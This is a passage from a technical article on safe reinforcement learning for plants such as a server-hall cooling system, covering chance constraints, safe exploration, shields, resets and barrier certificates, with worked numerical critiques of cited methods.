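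Proposition 3 offers an alternative for reversible systems with finitely many states. (A system is reversible if, in the long run, each transition happens as often as the opposite one.) It replaces the mixing time with the smallest long-run share $p_{\min}$ that any policy gives any state and the second-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ of the transition matrix, which measures how slowly the plant forgets:

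$$\gamma \ge \frac{1 - p_{\min}\epsilon}{1 - \lambda_\star p_{\min}\epsilon}$$

This condition becomes harder to meet as the plant gets safer. If a policy lets the plant overheat for only one minute in ten years, $p_{\min}$ is at most 0.00000019. With the toy plant's eigenvalue of 0.8 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ would have to be 500 years. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concede that neither result is fully satisfactory numerically and that $p_{\min}$ can be close to zero when a controller must avoid certain states.

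The assumption that every state has a positive long-run share under every policy also conflicts with Proposition 1. It implies that the unsafe states have a positive share, so every policy eventually leaves the safe set, but Proposition 1 assumes a policy that almost certainly never does. The derivation of the finite horizon is still valid, as in the example with 19 hot minutes a year, but a designer can't use both propositions for the same plant.

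### One run past the obstacles

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent crossing a square map with unknown round obstacles. They show one run of 2,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a required safety level of 0.99. The multiplier started at 20, far above the final values in the earlier experiment with resets, although the two experiments used different maps and safety levels. This large bonus pulled the agent strongly away whenever it entered an obstacle.

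The agent reached its goal after about 750 steps, taking a different route from the best one found offline. The share of its time spent in safe states stayed above 99%. If each update used two random runs of about 20 steps, the agent had made only about 19 updates when it reached the goal, so it had probably learned one route across the map rather than a policy for all of it.

The agent entered the obstacles a few times. The run met a requirement on the share of time in the safe set, but the joint constraint concerns staying there for the whole run, which the agent failed to do. A plant with the same record could be hot for up to 20 of its first 2,000 minutes. The discounted limit would not have given a useful guarantee for the whole run either, because covering 2,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ would require keeping the discounted total of unsafe steps below about $3 \times 10^{-47}$. One run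 also can't show how often the algorithm succeeds.

### Two flags and a clock

Cordiano and colleagues (2026) avoid the union bound by counting only the first unsafe step. They add two flags to the state. "Safe so far" starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the plant first leaves the safe set. "First violation now" is 1 at that step and 0 at every other. If $\xi_t$ and $\psi_t$ are the two flags, then after a safe start

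$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \xi_t - \xi_{t+1}$$

For a plant that overheats twice, the flags look like this:

| Minute | Plant | Safe so far, $\xi$ | First violation now, $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | hot | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | hot | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | normal | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | hot | 0 | 0 |

The second flag adds up to 1 on any run that ever leaves the safe set and to 0 on any run that doesn't. Its expected sum is therefore exactly the probability of leaving:

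$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\right] = \Pr(\text{the plant ever leaves the safe set}) \le \varepsilon$$

An hour of overheating adds 1, rather than 60, to this sum, so the constraint is no stricter than the owner asked for. The sum is also undiscounted, so a violation in ten years counts as much as one today.

The running cost $\ell_t$, such as the electricity bill, is discounted in this formulation, unlike the probability of leaving the safe set. A third addition to the state, $\phi_t = \gamma^t$, acts as a clock so that the policy can account for this difference. With a penalty $\lambda$ on leaving the safe set, the cost of each step is $\phi_t\,\ell_t + \lambda\,\psi_t$.

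Because of this mismatch, the best policy under this objective takes its risks on the first day and gives almost no weight to electricity costs afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, saving \$1 a minute from the second day onwards has a total discounted value of \$0.00005 at the start. If the price of leaving the safe set is \$50, the controller should give up all those savings to reduce the probability of leaving by about one in a million. A plant that runs for years would need a $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

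More worryingly, the joint constraint stops mattering after the first violation, so from then on the best policy minimizes only the running cost. If keeping the plant hot saves electricity, the controller will then keep it hot forever. The designer could include damage from later hot minutes in the running cost. An operator could also reset the flags after each incident, but each reset would allow another $\varepsilon$ of risk.

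### Raising the price until the risk fits

Cordiano and colleagues find the policy by dual ascent, which is similar to a primal-dual method but solves the priced problem completely at each round. The price starts at zero. Dynamic programming finds the best policy at the current price, using the plant's known dynamics and the distribution of its disturbances. The algorithm then updates the price with

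$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha_k\,(\text{risk}_{k+1} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\text{risk}_{k+1}$ is the new policy's probability of ever leaving the safe set. The step sizes $\alpha_k$ shrink, but slowly enough that the price can still reach any value; $1/k$ is one possibility.

Strong duality justifies replacing the limit on risk with a penalty for risk. Choosing between two policies at random at the start can give any weighted average of their costs and risks, so the achievable combinations of cost and risk form a convex set. The proof also needs a policy whose risk is strictly below $\varepsilon$, but the paper prints this condition with the sign reversed, which only requires a policy that meets a looser limit.

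Dual ascent does not always end with a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the risk limit, contrary to the paper's main convergence claim. Suppose the allowed risk is 10%, and a plant can start up quickly, with a 20% risk of leaving the safe set, or slowly, with no risk but an extra cost of \$10. The only deterministic policy within the limit is to start slowly, but choosing between the two at random with equal probability also meets the limit and lowers the expected extra cost to \$5.

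Below a price of \$50, the quick start is cheaper, so the algorithm picks it and then raises the price because the risk exceeds the limit. Above \$50, the algorithm picks the slow start and lowers the price. The price settles at \$50, where both options have the same total cost, but the policy keeps switching between them. Choosing between them by coin flip would meet the limit at an average cost of \$5. Neither deterministic choice does as well, because the quick start has twice the allowed risk and the slow start costs \$10.

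The proof correctly shows that the risk averaged over the rounds ends up within the limit. It then assumes that the risks of successive policies converge to the final policy's risk, but a tie can prevent this. A designer can instead measure the risk of the last few policies in simulation and keep one that meets the limit, even if it performs worse.

### Training on a model

Dynamic programming over every combination of temperatures, flags, clock and price would take too long for a real plant, so Cordiano and colleagues approximate its results with two neural networks, trained offline in two stages.

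The first network estimates the lowest future running cost once the plant has left the safe set and safety no longer matters. The second estimates the lowest future cost while the plant is still safe, including a penalty $\lambda$ for leaving the safe set, and takes $\lambda$ as an input. For each sampled state, clock value and $\lambda$, the algorithm tries many actions and simulates many disturbances. If the next state is safe, it uses the second network's estimate for that state. If not, it adds $\lambda$ to the first network's estimate. It then trains the second network towards the lowest result among the actions and repeats the process.

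In operation, a quick search finds the right penalty for leaving the safe set, given the plant's actual starting state. The controller then needs to look only one step ahead, because the network estimates everything after that. Training requires no resets of the real plant and causes no violations on it, but the risk limit holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Long horizons remain difficult even with a perfect model. Starting from estimates of zero, dynamic programming accounts for only $h$ steps after $h$ rounds. Suppose a plant has an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set in each one-minute step. After 1,000 rounds the computed risk is about 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%, although the plant is certain to leave the safe set eventually. Discounting reduces the weight of distant running costs, but the probability of ever leaving the safe set counts distant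 violations in full. A designer who stops when the values seem to have settled can therefore miss a risk that accumulates slowly.

Using neural networks also relies on the claim that the priced cost changes continuously with the state, and the proof has a gap here too. In a hall without active control, for example, any deviation from the target might grow by 10% a minute. The hall would stay safe forever if it started at exactly zero deviation, but would eventually leave the safe set from any other starting point, so the risk jumps from 0 to 1. An ordinary network can only smooth over this jump, and its risk estimates may be badly wrong nearby.

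### Results around an obstacle

The test system was a simulated vehicle that moved 0.8 units per step and whose only control input was its direction. It had to reach a target while keeping the probability of ever hitting a rectangular obstacle at or below 10%, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The researchers trained the networks on 200 sampled positions, half of them close to the obstacle.

They compared the result with a model predictive controller, which planned six steps ahead, took the first action and then planned again. Each plan had to avoid the obstacle in 25 sampled sequences of disturbances. The table shows the results of 200 simulated runs of 30 steps, all from one starting point behind the obstacle.

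| | Neural networks with flags | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average discounted cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Average computing time per step | 0.01 seconds | 2.94 seconds |

The comparison leaves out the time spent training the networks. Cordiano and colleagues also had to give the other controller an intermediate target, because six steps were too few to find a way around the obstacle, and they stopped its calculations after ten seconds. More sampled sequences would probably have made that controller safer but even slower to decide. The vehicle with flags saved some cost by taking the shortest route to the target once it had hit the obstacle, which is like the cooling plant stopping its cooling after the first hot minute.

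The researchers then tried 185 starting points around the obstacle, with 500 runs from each. The measured risk was within the limit at 168 points, between 10% and 20% at 11, and between 20% and 71% at the other six. The researchers suggest that approximation errors or too few training samples may have caused the excess risk. Ties between going around the obstacle and going through it might also contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

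Thirty steps are probably enough for this vehicle, because its target is far from the obstacle and the disturbances are bounded. For the cooling plant, they would cover half an hour.

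## Avoiding violations while learning

A controller that trains on a model can make its mistakes in simulation, but many plants have no model accurate enough for that. Their controllers have to learn on the plant itself, where they must avoid every irreversible mistake because the plant can't be reset. The usual rule for exploring is to take an action only if the controller already has a safe way to continue from every possible outcome.

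### A safe state that is a trap

A small grid illustrates why it isn't enough for the next state to be safe. Suppose a server hall can be cool, warm or hot, and only hot is unsafe. A tank of chilled water can be full, half full or empty. At each step the controller picks one of three actions:

- Drawing on the tank cools the hall by one band, or keeps it cool, and lowers the tank by one level. This needs water in the tank.
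- Recharging fills the tank completely but warms the hall by one band, because the chillers are busy with the tank.
- Coasting switches the chillers off. This saves electricity and leaves the tank as it is, but it also warms the hall by one band.

| | Tank full | Tank half full | Tank empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hall | Can return to start | Start | Can return to start |
| Warm hall | Can return to start | Can return to start | Trap |

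All six states are safe, but in a warm hall with an empty tank, both available actions make the hall hot. A controller that checks only the next state might coast when the hall is cool and the tank is empty, which would leave it with no safe action one step later. If it instead recharges and then draws on the tank, it returns to a cool hall with an empty tank.

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed that an exploring agent should remain able to return with at least a chosen probability. On the grid, this requirement rules out coasting with an empty tank.

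Requiring a guaranteed return to the starting state can prevent learning. Suppose it is unknown whether a recharge fills the tank or adds only one level. Both give the same result from a half-full tank, so the controller has to recharge an empty tank to tell them apart. But if a recharge adds only one level, a plant that has emptied its tank can never return to the start. It can only alternate between a cool hall with an empty tank and a warm hall with a half-full one. A controller that requires a guaranteed return will therefore never empty the tank, and so can't learn how much a recharge adds.

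That alternation is safe, though, and it can go on forever. Many later methods accept a return to any state in a known safe set, usually a robust invariant set with a backup policy that keeps the system inside it. If the designer includes every state except the trap in this set, the controller may empty the tank and can then resolve the uncertainty with a single recharge.

### Expanding the safe region from inside

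In practice, the controller has to judge actions it has never tried. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) describe work that does this by extrapolating from safe data. Turchetta and colleagues used measurements to gain statistical confidence that unvisited states were safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues estimated the region from which a controller can bring a system back to rest, then explored inside that region to expand it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2017 version of Berkenkamp's method relied on manual resets at every time step.

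In an account published in February 2026, Yang and colleagues start from an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The set must contain the true next state. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs in which every state respects the limit and every possible next state is itself paired with at least one action in the zone. A controller that picks only actions from the zone therefore always has a safe action available.

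A cooling example shows how the zone grows. Suppose a hall at 24 degrees stays there with its fans at 50%, and the backup policy can handle any temperature up to 26. The designer knows that slowing the fans by one percentage point raises the next temperature by at most 0.1 degrees. The controller may then slow the fans to as little as 30%, because the next temperature can't exceed 26.

The true effect is 0.05 degrees per point, so the controller measures only 25 degrees at 30%. This allows it to try 20% the next time the hall is at 24 degrees. It then measures 25.5 degrees, which allows 15%, and the measurement at 15% allows 12.5%. The lowest allowed speed approaches 10%, the speed at which the hall would reach 26 degrees, but never falls below it.

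At that point the zone can't grow without a better model, and data from inside the zone can't improve the model. Yang and colleagues call this an equilibrium and argue that safe exploration should aim to reach it. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and finding the least uncertain model for the current zone. They prove that the zone only grows, the uncertainty only shrinks, and both converge to the equilibrium.

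They also prove that a zone already the largest for its model can never expand without some assumption of continuity, because data from inside it would then carry no information about the outside. A looser bound also slows learning. If the designer could only promise at most 1 degree per point, the controller would need 55 trials instead of four to get within 0.125 degrees of the 26-degree boundary.

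On classic control tasks, SEE reached the equilibrium within a few iterations and without violations. Its safety requirement suits a continuing task because a run can't stop early to avoid a violation. However, the theory covers only deterministic systems, and it assumes that the experimenter can start a run from any state. An operator can't place a working plant at the edge of its zone to collect data there. Finding the least uncertain model is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm approximates it.

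### SageDynX: learning in one uninterrupted run

Prajapat and colleagues removed the need to choose starting states with SageDynX, an algorithm from 2025 that also allows for noise. The system follows

$$x_{k+1} = f^\star(x_k, u_k) + \eta_k$$

where $u_k$ is the action, $f^\star$ is unknown and the noise $\eta_k$ never exceeds a known bound. The learner models $f^\star$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near existing data and large elsewhere. For each state variable $i$, the learner treats a function $f$ as plausible if

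$$|f_i(x,u) - \mu_i(x,u)| \le \sqrt{\beta_i}\;\sigma_i(x,u) \quad \text{for all } x, u$$

The factor is $\sqrt{\beta_i} = B_i + \sqrt{I_i + 2\ln(n/\delta)}$, where $B_i$ bounds the complexity of the true function, $I_i$ grows with the information in the data, $n$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. With six variables, $B_i = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the band extends 5.6 standard deviations on each side before any data arrive. Reducing the risk to 0.001 widens it only to 6.2.

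With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics stay inside these bands at every update, however many there are. The learner plans for the worst possible noise, so it can violate a constraint only if the bands are wrong. The probability of any violation over the whole run is therefore at most $\delta$, as a joint chance constraint requires.

The theory needs several other assumptions:

- The plant starts in a known safe set, where a known policy can keep it under every plausible model and all possible noise, with a margin to spare.
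- Under every plausible model, the controller can steer the plant between any two states of the safe set within a fixed time.
- The dynamics, rewards and policies are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the input causes at most a proportional change in the output.
- The amount that data can reveal about the dynamics grows slowly enough with the number of measurements. Common Gaussian process models satisfy this on bounded regions.
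- For the guarantee on reward, the learner already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within a small tolerance.

SageDynX then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best reward that any plausible model would allow. This is the optimistic estimate.
2. Find the policy with the best reward that the learner can guarantee, among policies that are safe under all plausible models and end in the safe set. This is the pessimistic estimate.
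3. If the two estimates are close enough, return to the safe set and use the policy from step 2.
4. Otherwise, plan a route that is safe under all plausible models, ends in the safe set, and passes through a poorly understood state under at least one of them.
5. Follow the route until it has produced an informative measurement, update the model, and plan again from there.

The plant can always return safely to the safe set. If step 4 finds no informative route from the current state, the plant goes back to that set and the search restarts from there. Prajapat and colleagues say that this typically doesn't happen in practice.

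The main difficulty is that a learner can't steer precisely to an informative state when it doesn't know the dynamics. It can still learn, because missing the target is informative too. If the system follows the planned route closely, the learner gets data from the poorly understood state. If the system strays further than noise and small model errors could explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner can use the data to find where.

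For this to work, the planned uncertainty has to exceed a threshold

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L + L_w)^k$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the uncertainty that makes a measurement worth having, $\bar\eta$ is the noise bound and $H$ is the length of the plan. $L$ limits how fast two nearby trajectories can separate, and $L_w$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes between states. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, $\epsilon_c = 0.01$ degrees and $\bar\eta = 0.05$ degrees, a 30-minute plan has to aim for an uncertainty of about 1 degree, but a 60-minute plan has to aim for 18 degrees, which is useless in a server hall. If $L + L_w$ is below 1, the required uncertainty stays bounded however long the plan is. The method therefore suits systems that tend to settle on their own, or tasks that need only short plans.

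With probability at least $1-\delta$, SageDynX never violates a constraint and stops exploring after a finite time. The final policy's reward over the planning horizon is then within $K\epsilon$ of the best any policy could earn while keeping a margin of $\epsilon$ from the constraints. This comparison excludes policies that the learner could reach only by passing through unsafe ones. $K$ is a constant above 10, and the noise limits how small $\epsilon$ can be.

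The time bound can be enormous. For a common model of very smooth dynamics with $n$ state variables, the number of samples grows like $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{2n}$. Prajapat and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than roughly $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{n/2}$, and they describe their strategy as close to optimal for such models. But with six state variables and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 930,000, ignoring constants.

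The researchers tested SageDynX on models of a drone tracing a heart shape in disturbed air and a car following a racetrack, with ten random seeds each. One comparison method never learned, and another spent the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) exploring before it pursued the task. The researchers measured regret as the distance from the position reached by a controller that knew the dynamics exactly. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the other methods on both tasks. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, far less than the minute available to a cooling controller.

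The safety guarantee has no time limit, but the reward guarantee covers only the finite planning horizon. Prajapat and colleagues name this as a limitation. A cooling controller that plans an hour ahead could perform near-optimally for that hour and still neglect a tank it will need in the evening.

### SOOPER and SBSRL still use episodes

Two related methods from 2026 also aim for safety throughout learning, but both use episodes. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious policy from old data or a simulator. At each step it adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its preferred action and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. The learner may act only if

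$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate. Otherwise the cautious policy acts.

The learner trains in a simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. Its final reward is then a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. This rewards the learner for finding actions that earn more without triggering the takeover. It also turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard algorithms can solve. Wendl and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost over all episodes and tested SOOPER on real hardware.

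SOOPER ends each run after a set number of steps and resets the system. Without those resets, it would have the usual weakness of discounted costs, which is that late violations count for very little. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ignoring the added penalty for model uncertainty, a plant with more than 0.0043 left in its budget at minute 1,000 could stay hot forever without exceeding that budget.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) limits the expected cost of each fixed-length episode. Its method, SBSRL, needs at least one policy that stays below the limit by some margin under every initially plausible model. Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so SBSRL draws a sample of models and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in all of them. It also requires each episode to collect enough information, so it explores only when the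 most rewarding policy wouldn't collect enough.

The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the true dynamics. For $n$ state variables, the required number of samples is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\bigl(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\bigr)}$$

where $\phi$ increases as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one state variable requires about 680 samples and six require about 50 trillion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but with fewer samples the evidence for safety is experimental. SageDynX's implementation also checks a finite number of sampled models, so its tests don't by themselves confirm the guarantee for all plausible ones.

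### A shield with a shrinking allowance

A shield is a program that checks each action a learner proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, combine a shield with two policies. The task policy pursues reward, and the backup policy tries only to avoid unsafe states. At step $t$, the task policy's action goes ahead if

$$\Pr(\text{the plant ever becomes unsafe} \mid \text{this action now, backup policy afterwards}) < \epsilon_t$$

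Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The shield can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as requiring a chiller to stay off for ten minutes after it stops. A small automaton tracks the relevant history and becomes part of the state.

The allowances $\epsilon_t$ must have a finite sum, since a constant risk at each step would add up without limit. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest making each allowance inversely proportional to the square of the step number. If the total is 0.01, step $n$ gets $0.06/(\pi^2 n^2)$.

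| Step | Allowed risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 6 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 6 in a billion |
| 525,600 (one year) | 2 in 100 trillion |

The backup policy therefore takes over more and more often. Suppose its lifetime risk is at least one in a million from every state the plant can reach. From step 78 onwards, the allowance is smaller than that, so the shield rejects every action of the task policy, and the plant stops improving after little more than an hour. Allowances proportional to $1/n^{1.1}$ shrink more slowly, leaving about 5 in 10 million at step 1,000, but they also tend to zero.

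The task policy can keep control indefinitely only if its actions eventually carry no risk because they keep the plant where the backup policy is certain to succeed. The shield then works much like a check on a robust invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget from which only the immediate risk of each step is subtracted, so minutes without risk use none of it. This is less wasteful, but a small risk that recurs every minute still exhausts the budget.

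The main safety theorem needs a correction. It requires the backup policy's initial risk to be below $\epsilon$ and the allowances to add up to at most $\epsilon$, but these conditions don't guarantee its conclusion that the total risk is at most $\epsilon$. The proof includes the task policy's risks but omits risks that the backup policy has already taken. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the backup policy acts first, with a 0.9% chance of immediate failure. If the plant survives, the task policy takes an action with a 0.15% risk, which is within the second allowance of 0.152%. The total risk is then 1.05%, although the plant meets all the theorem's conditions. The backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances is a valid bound, so a designer can repair the guarantee by keeping that total at or below $\epsilon$.

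RECREG has three modes, and only the one with known transition probabilities is safe from the start. The second mode estimates the probabilities from data. Its theorem requires a number of visits to each state-action pair that grows like $(H/\epsilon_t)^2$, where $H$ is the time within which danger must become apparent and $\epsilon_t$ is the allowance at step $t$. With $H = 60$ minutes, this would be around $10^{20}$ visits at step 1,000. The third mode learns the risks directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

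The assumption about $H$ is also strong for a long run, because a one-hour check can miss a small risk that recurs every minute.

In tests on small simulated tasks, the mode with known probabilities kept 99.7% of episodes safe in a simplified Pacman game that required 99%. On a media-streaming task that required 96%, it kept 95.1% safe, with a reported uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli measured these rates per episode. If a plant had a 99.7% chance of staying safe in each 1,000-minute block, independent of the other blocks, it would have only about a 21% chance of going a year without overheating.

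### What has to be true before learning starts

All these guarantees depend on things the designer has to get right before the learner takes its first action. One is a safe start. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs only one control setting that is known to be safe, but it can't begin without one. As in the unstable hall described earlier, starting within the limits isn't enough for a guarantee if the starting point is outside the invariant interval.

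The backup policy must also work from every state in which it may have to take over. An existing thermostat is an obvious candidate, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If overheating occurs at random at a constant rate, ten years without an incident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 26% chance of overheating in the next year. During those ten years, the thermostat also encountered only states that its own actions led to. A learner that runs the tank low before handing over control may leave the thermostat in a state it has never encountered.

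Wrong noise bounds are harder to notice. Suppose the designer of the unstable hall assumes disturbances of at most 2.2 degrees, but they occasionally reach 2.6. Three such disturbances in a row can take the hall from 4 degrees, the edge of the supposedly invariant interval, to 4.4, 4.88 and then 5.46, past its limit of 5. The stated risk of 1% doesn't include this, because it is the risk of misleading data when the assumptions are true. For the same reason, the stated risk for a Gaussian process doesn't include a wrong complexity bound $B$. If the real dynamics change more abruptly than $B$ allows, the bands can be too narrow where the learner has no data.

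Very cautious bounds also have a drawback, because they can leave the designer with no safe set to start from. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the noise may be conservative and suggest replacing it with probabilistic predictions, which would give a weaker guarantee.

### When a reset is possible but expensive

Some systems allow resets, but these take effort. For example, a technician can put a fallen robot back on its feet or refill a plant's tank from a truck. Nguyen and Cheng treat each reset as a constraint violation. Entering a state that needs a reset incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost is zero. An episode is a fixed number of steps, and each episode starts where the previous one ended unless a reset occurred. The learner earns no reward for the rest of an episode after a reset, so it can't benefit from triggering one.

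CMDPs with different starting states generally have no optimal policy in common, but a limit of zero removes this problem. To avoid resets, a policy must pick, in every state it visits, an action that keeps the chance of a later reset at zero. These actions depend on the current state and the time left in the episode, not on where the episode started. The learner can therefore remove all other actions and look for the most rewarding policy using only the remaining actions. That policy is optimal from every start that allows a reset-free episode. This would fail with a limit of 1%, because how much risk to take now would depend on how much the policy had already taken.

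The learner doesn't know in advance which actions to delete. Nguyen and Cheng therefore set up a game between a player who chooses the policy and a player who sets the price of a reset. For a policy $\pi$ and a price $\lambda$, the score is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\, V_c(\pi)$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward and $V_c$ is the probability of a reset in the episode. The price may depend on the starting state. Raising it by 1 lowers the score by exactly $V_c$, so

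$$V_c(\pi) = L(\pi, \lambda) - L(\pi, \lambda + 1)$$

The expected number of resets is bounded by how far the two players fall short of their best choices. If both shortfalls grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so do the number of resets and the lost reward.

For systems with linear features, Nguyen and Cheng bound both totals by about $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the episode length and $K$ is the number of episodes. An episode can have at most one reset, so the bound is informative only when it is below $K$. With ten features, that takes more than $10^{15}$ episodes if each lasts 1,000 minutes, and more than ten million if each lasts ten steps. The result shows that resets can become rare, but not how many a technician will have to perform. Nguyen and Cheng leave a version without episodes to future work.

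Robotics researchers have also trained robots to perform their own resets. One approach, used in *Leave no Trace*, is to train a second policy that returns the robot to a good starting state. Nguyen and Cheng explain that such methods need either advance knowledge of which states require a reset or demonstrations of the task. Another approach trains a robot on several tasks at once, so that one task prepares for the next. For example, after picking up an object, a robot can practise putting it down, which sets up the next attempt at picking it up. A person still has to specify the order of the tasks, and neither approach had proven guarantees when Nguyen and Cheng wrote in 2023.

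Brogat-Motte and colleagues added guarantees in 2025 for systems that can be reset only from some states. Their example is a batch chemical reactor, which an operator can often reset early on but not after an irreversible reaction. Their method learns how the system moves and estimates the probabilities that it will be safe and that it will end up where a reset is possible. It then runs the most informative experiment for which cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough, and stops when no permitted experiment would add much information.

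The method's formal safety requirement is weaker than a joint chance constraint because it limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment separately. The risk of losing the ability to reset also accumulates across experiments. If each experiment has a 1% chance of ending where no reset is possible, there is a 63% chance that this happens at least once in 100 experiments. The method can't continue after that because every experiment has to begin from the same distribution of starting states.

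## Certifying a policy before it is left running

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the owner of the cooling plant may want to leave it running for years without supervision. Test runs beforehand only support claims about periods as long as the tests, so a claim about an endless run needs a proof, usually one that uses a barrier certificate.

### What test runs can show

Suppose each test run has a probability $p$ of leaving the safe set. The chance that $n$ independent runs all stay inside is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, one can rule out any $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

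$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 300 one-day runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the risk per day is at most about 1%. But a plant with a 1% risk every day has less than a 3% chance of running for a year without a failure. To show that the risk over a 20-year life is at most 1%, the owner needs 300 runs of 20 years each, all without a failure. At one step a minute, that is about 3 billion steps, which a simulator doing a million steps a second would finish in under an hour.

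The length of the runs is a harder problem than their number. If mineral deposits would clog the pipes in year 21, all 300 runs could still show no failure. Wu and colleagues note that the simulated horizon limits every method based on sampled runs. To check one of their own examples, they simulated 1,000 runs from each of 100,000 starting states. At one step a minute, the runs would total about 190,000 years of operation, but none would last more than 17 hours. Short runs can be added together only if the risk doesn't depend on how long the plant has been running.

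The rule of three also assumes that the designer picked the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a 10% risk per run, and the designer tests each one 29 times. A policy that passes all 29 tests appears, with 95% confidence, to have a risk below 10%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes all its tests by luck is 62%.

### A function that bounds the risk

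A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns each state a number, roughly a danger score. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give the standard conditions:

$$B(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } x, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \text{ for every unsafe } x,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\bigr] \le B(x) \text{ for every safe } x$$

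The last condition means that the score never rises in expectation while the plant is safe. If $B$ meets all the conditions, the probability of ever leaving the safe set from state $x_0$ is at most $B(x_0)$.

1. Imagine that the plant freezes at the moment it leaves the safe set. This doesn't change whether it leaves.
2. The expected score of the frozen plant never rises, so after $T$ minutes it is still at most $B(x_0)$.
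3. In every run that has left the safe set by then, the score is at least 1. In every other run it is at least 0. The expected score is therefore at least the probability of having left.
4. So the probability of leaving within $T$ minutes is at most $B(x_0)$. This limit is the same for every $T$, so it also holds for the endless run.

The general result is Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with \$1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$100. Markov's inequality gives the same 1% bound for any one moment chosen in advance, and Ville's inequality extends it to all moments together.

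The hall with the imprecise valve, where the safe range is ±5 degrees around the target, has a simple certificate. If $x$ is the deviation from the target in degrees, the function $B(x) = (x/5)^2$ reaches 1 at the edge of the safe range, and its expected value after each minute is 26% of its current value. At 0.4 degrees off target, $B(x)$ is 0.0064, so the risk of ever leaving the range from there is at most 0.64%. The earlier calculation, which added up a separate bound for every minute, gave a looser bound of 0.9%.

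From 4 degrees off target, the same certificate gives a bound of 64%. The function $(x/5)^{100}$ also meets all the conditions, and for the same hall, policy and starting point it gives a bound of about 2 in 10 billion. A high starting value can therefore come from a badly chosen certificate rather than a dangerous plant.

### When the score may rise a little

Often the designer can only find a function whose expected value rises by at most some small amount $c$ per step. Step 2 of the proof then gives an expected score of at most $B(x_0) + cT$ after $T$ steps, and the rest of the argument is unchanged:

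$$\Pr(\text{the plant leaves within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cT$$

The finite-period bound mentioned earlier as a fallback has this form. For a cooling plant with a starting value of 0.001 and $c = 10^{-6}$, it gives the following.

| Period | Bound on the risk of leaving |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.24% |
| 9,000 minutes (about six days) | 1% |
| 30 days | 4.4% |
| 1 year | 53% |
| About 1.9 years | 100% |

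With $c = 0$, the bound would stay at 0.1% forever. Cordiano and colleagues mention the linear loss of guaranteed safety when $c > 0$ as a typical drawback of stochastic barrier functions.

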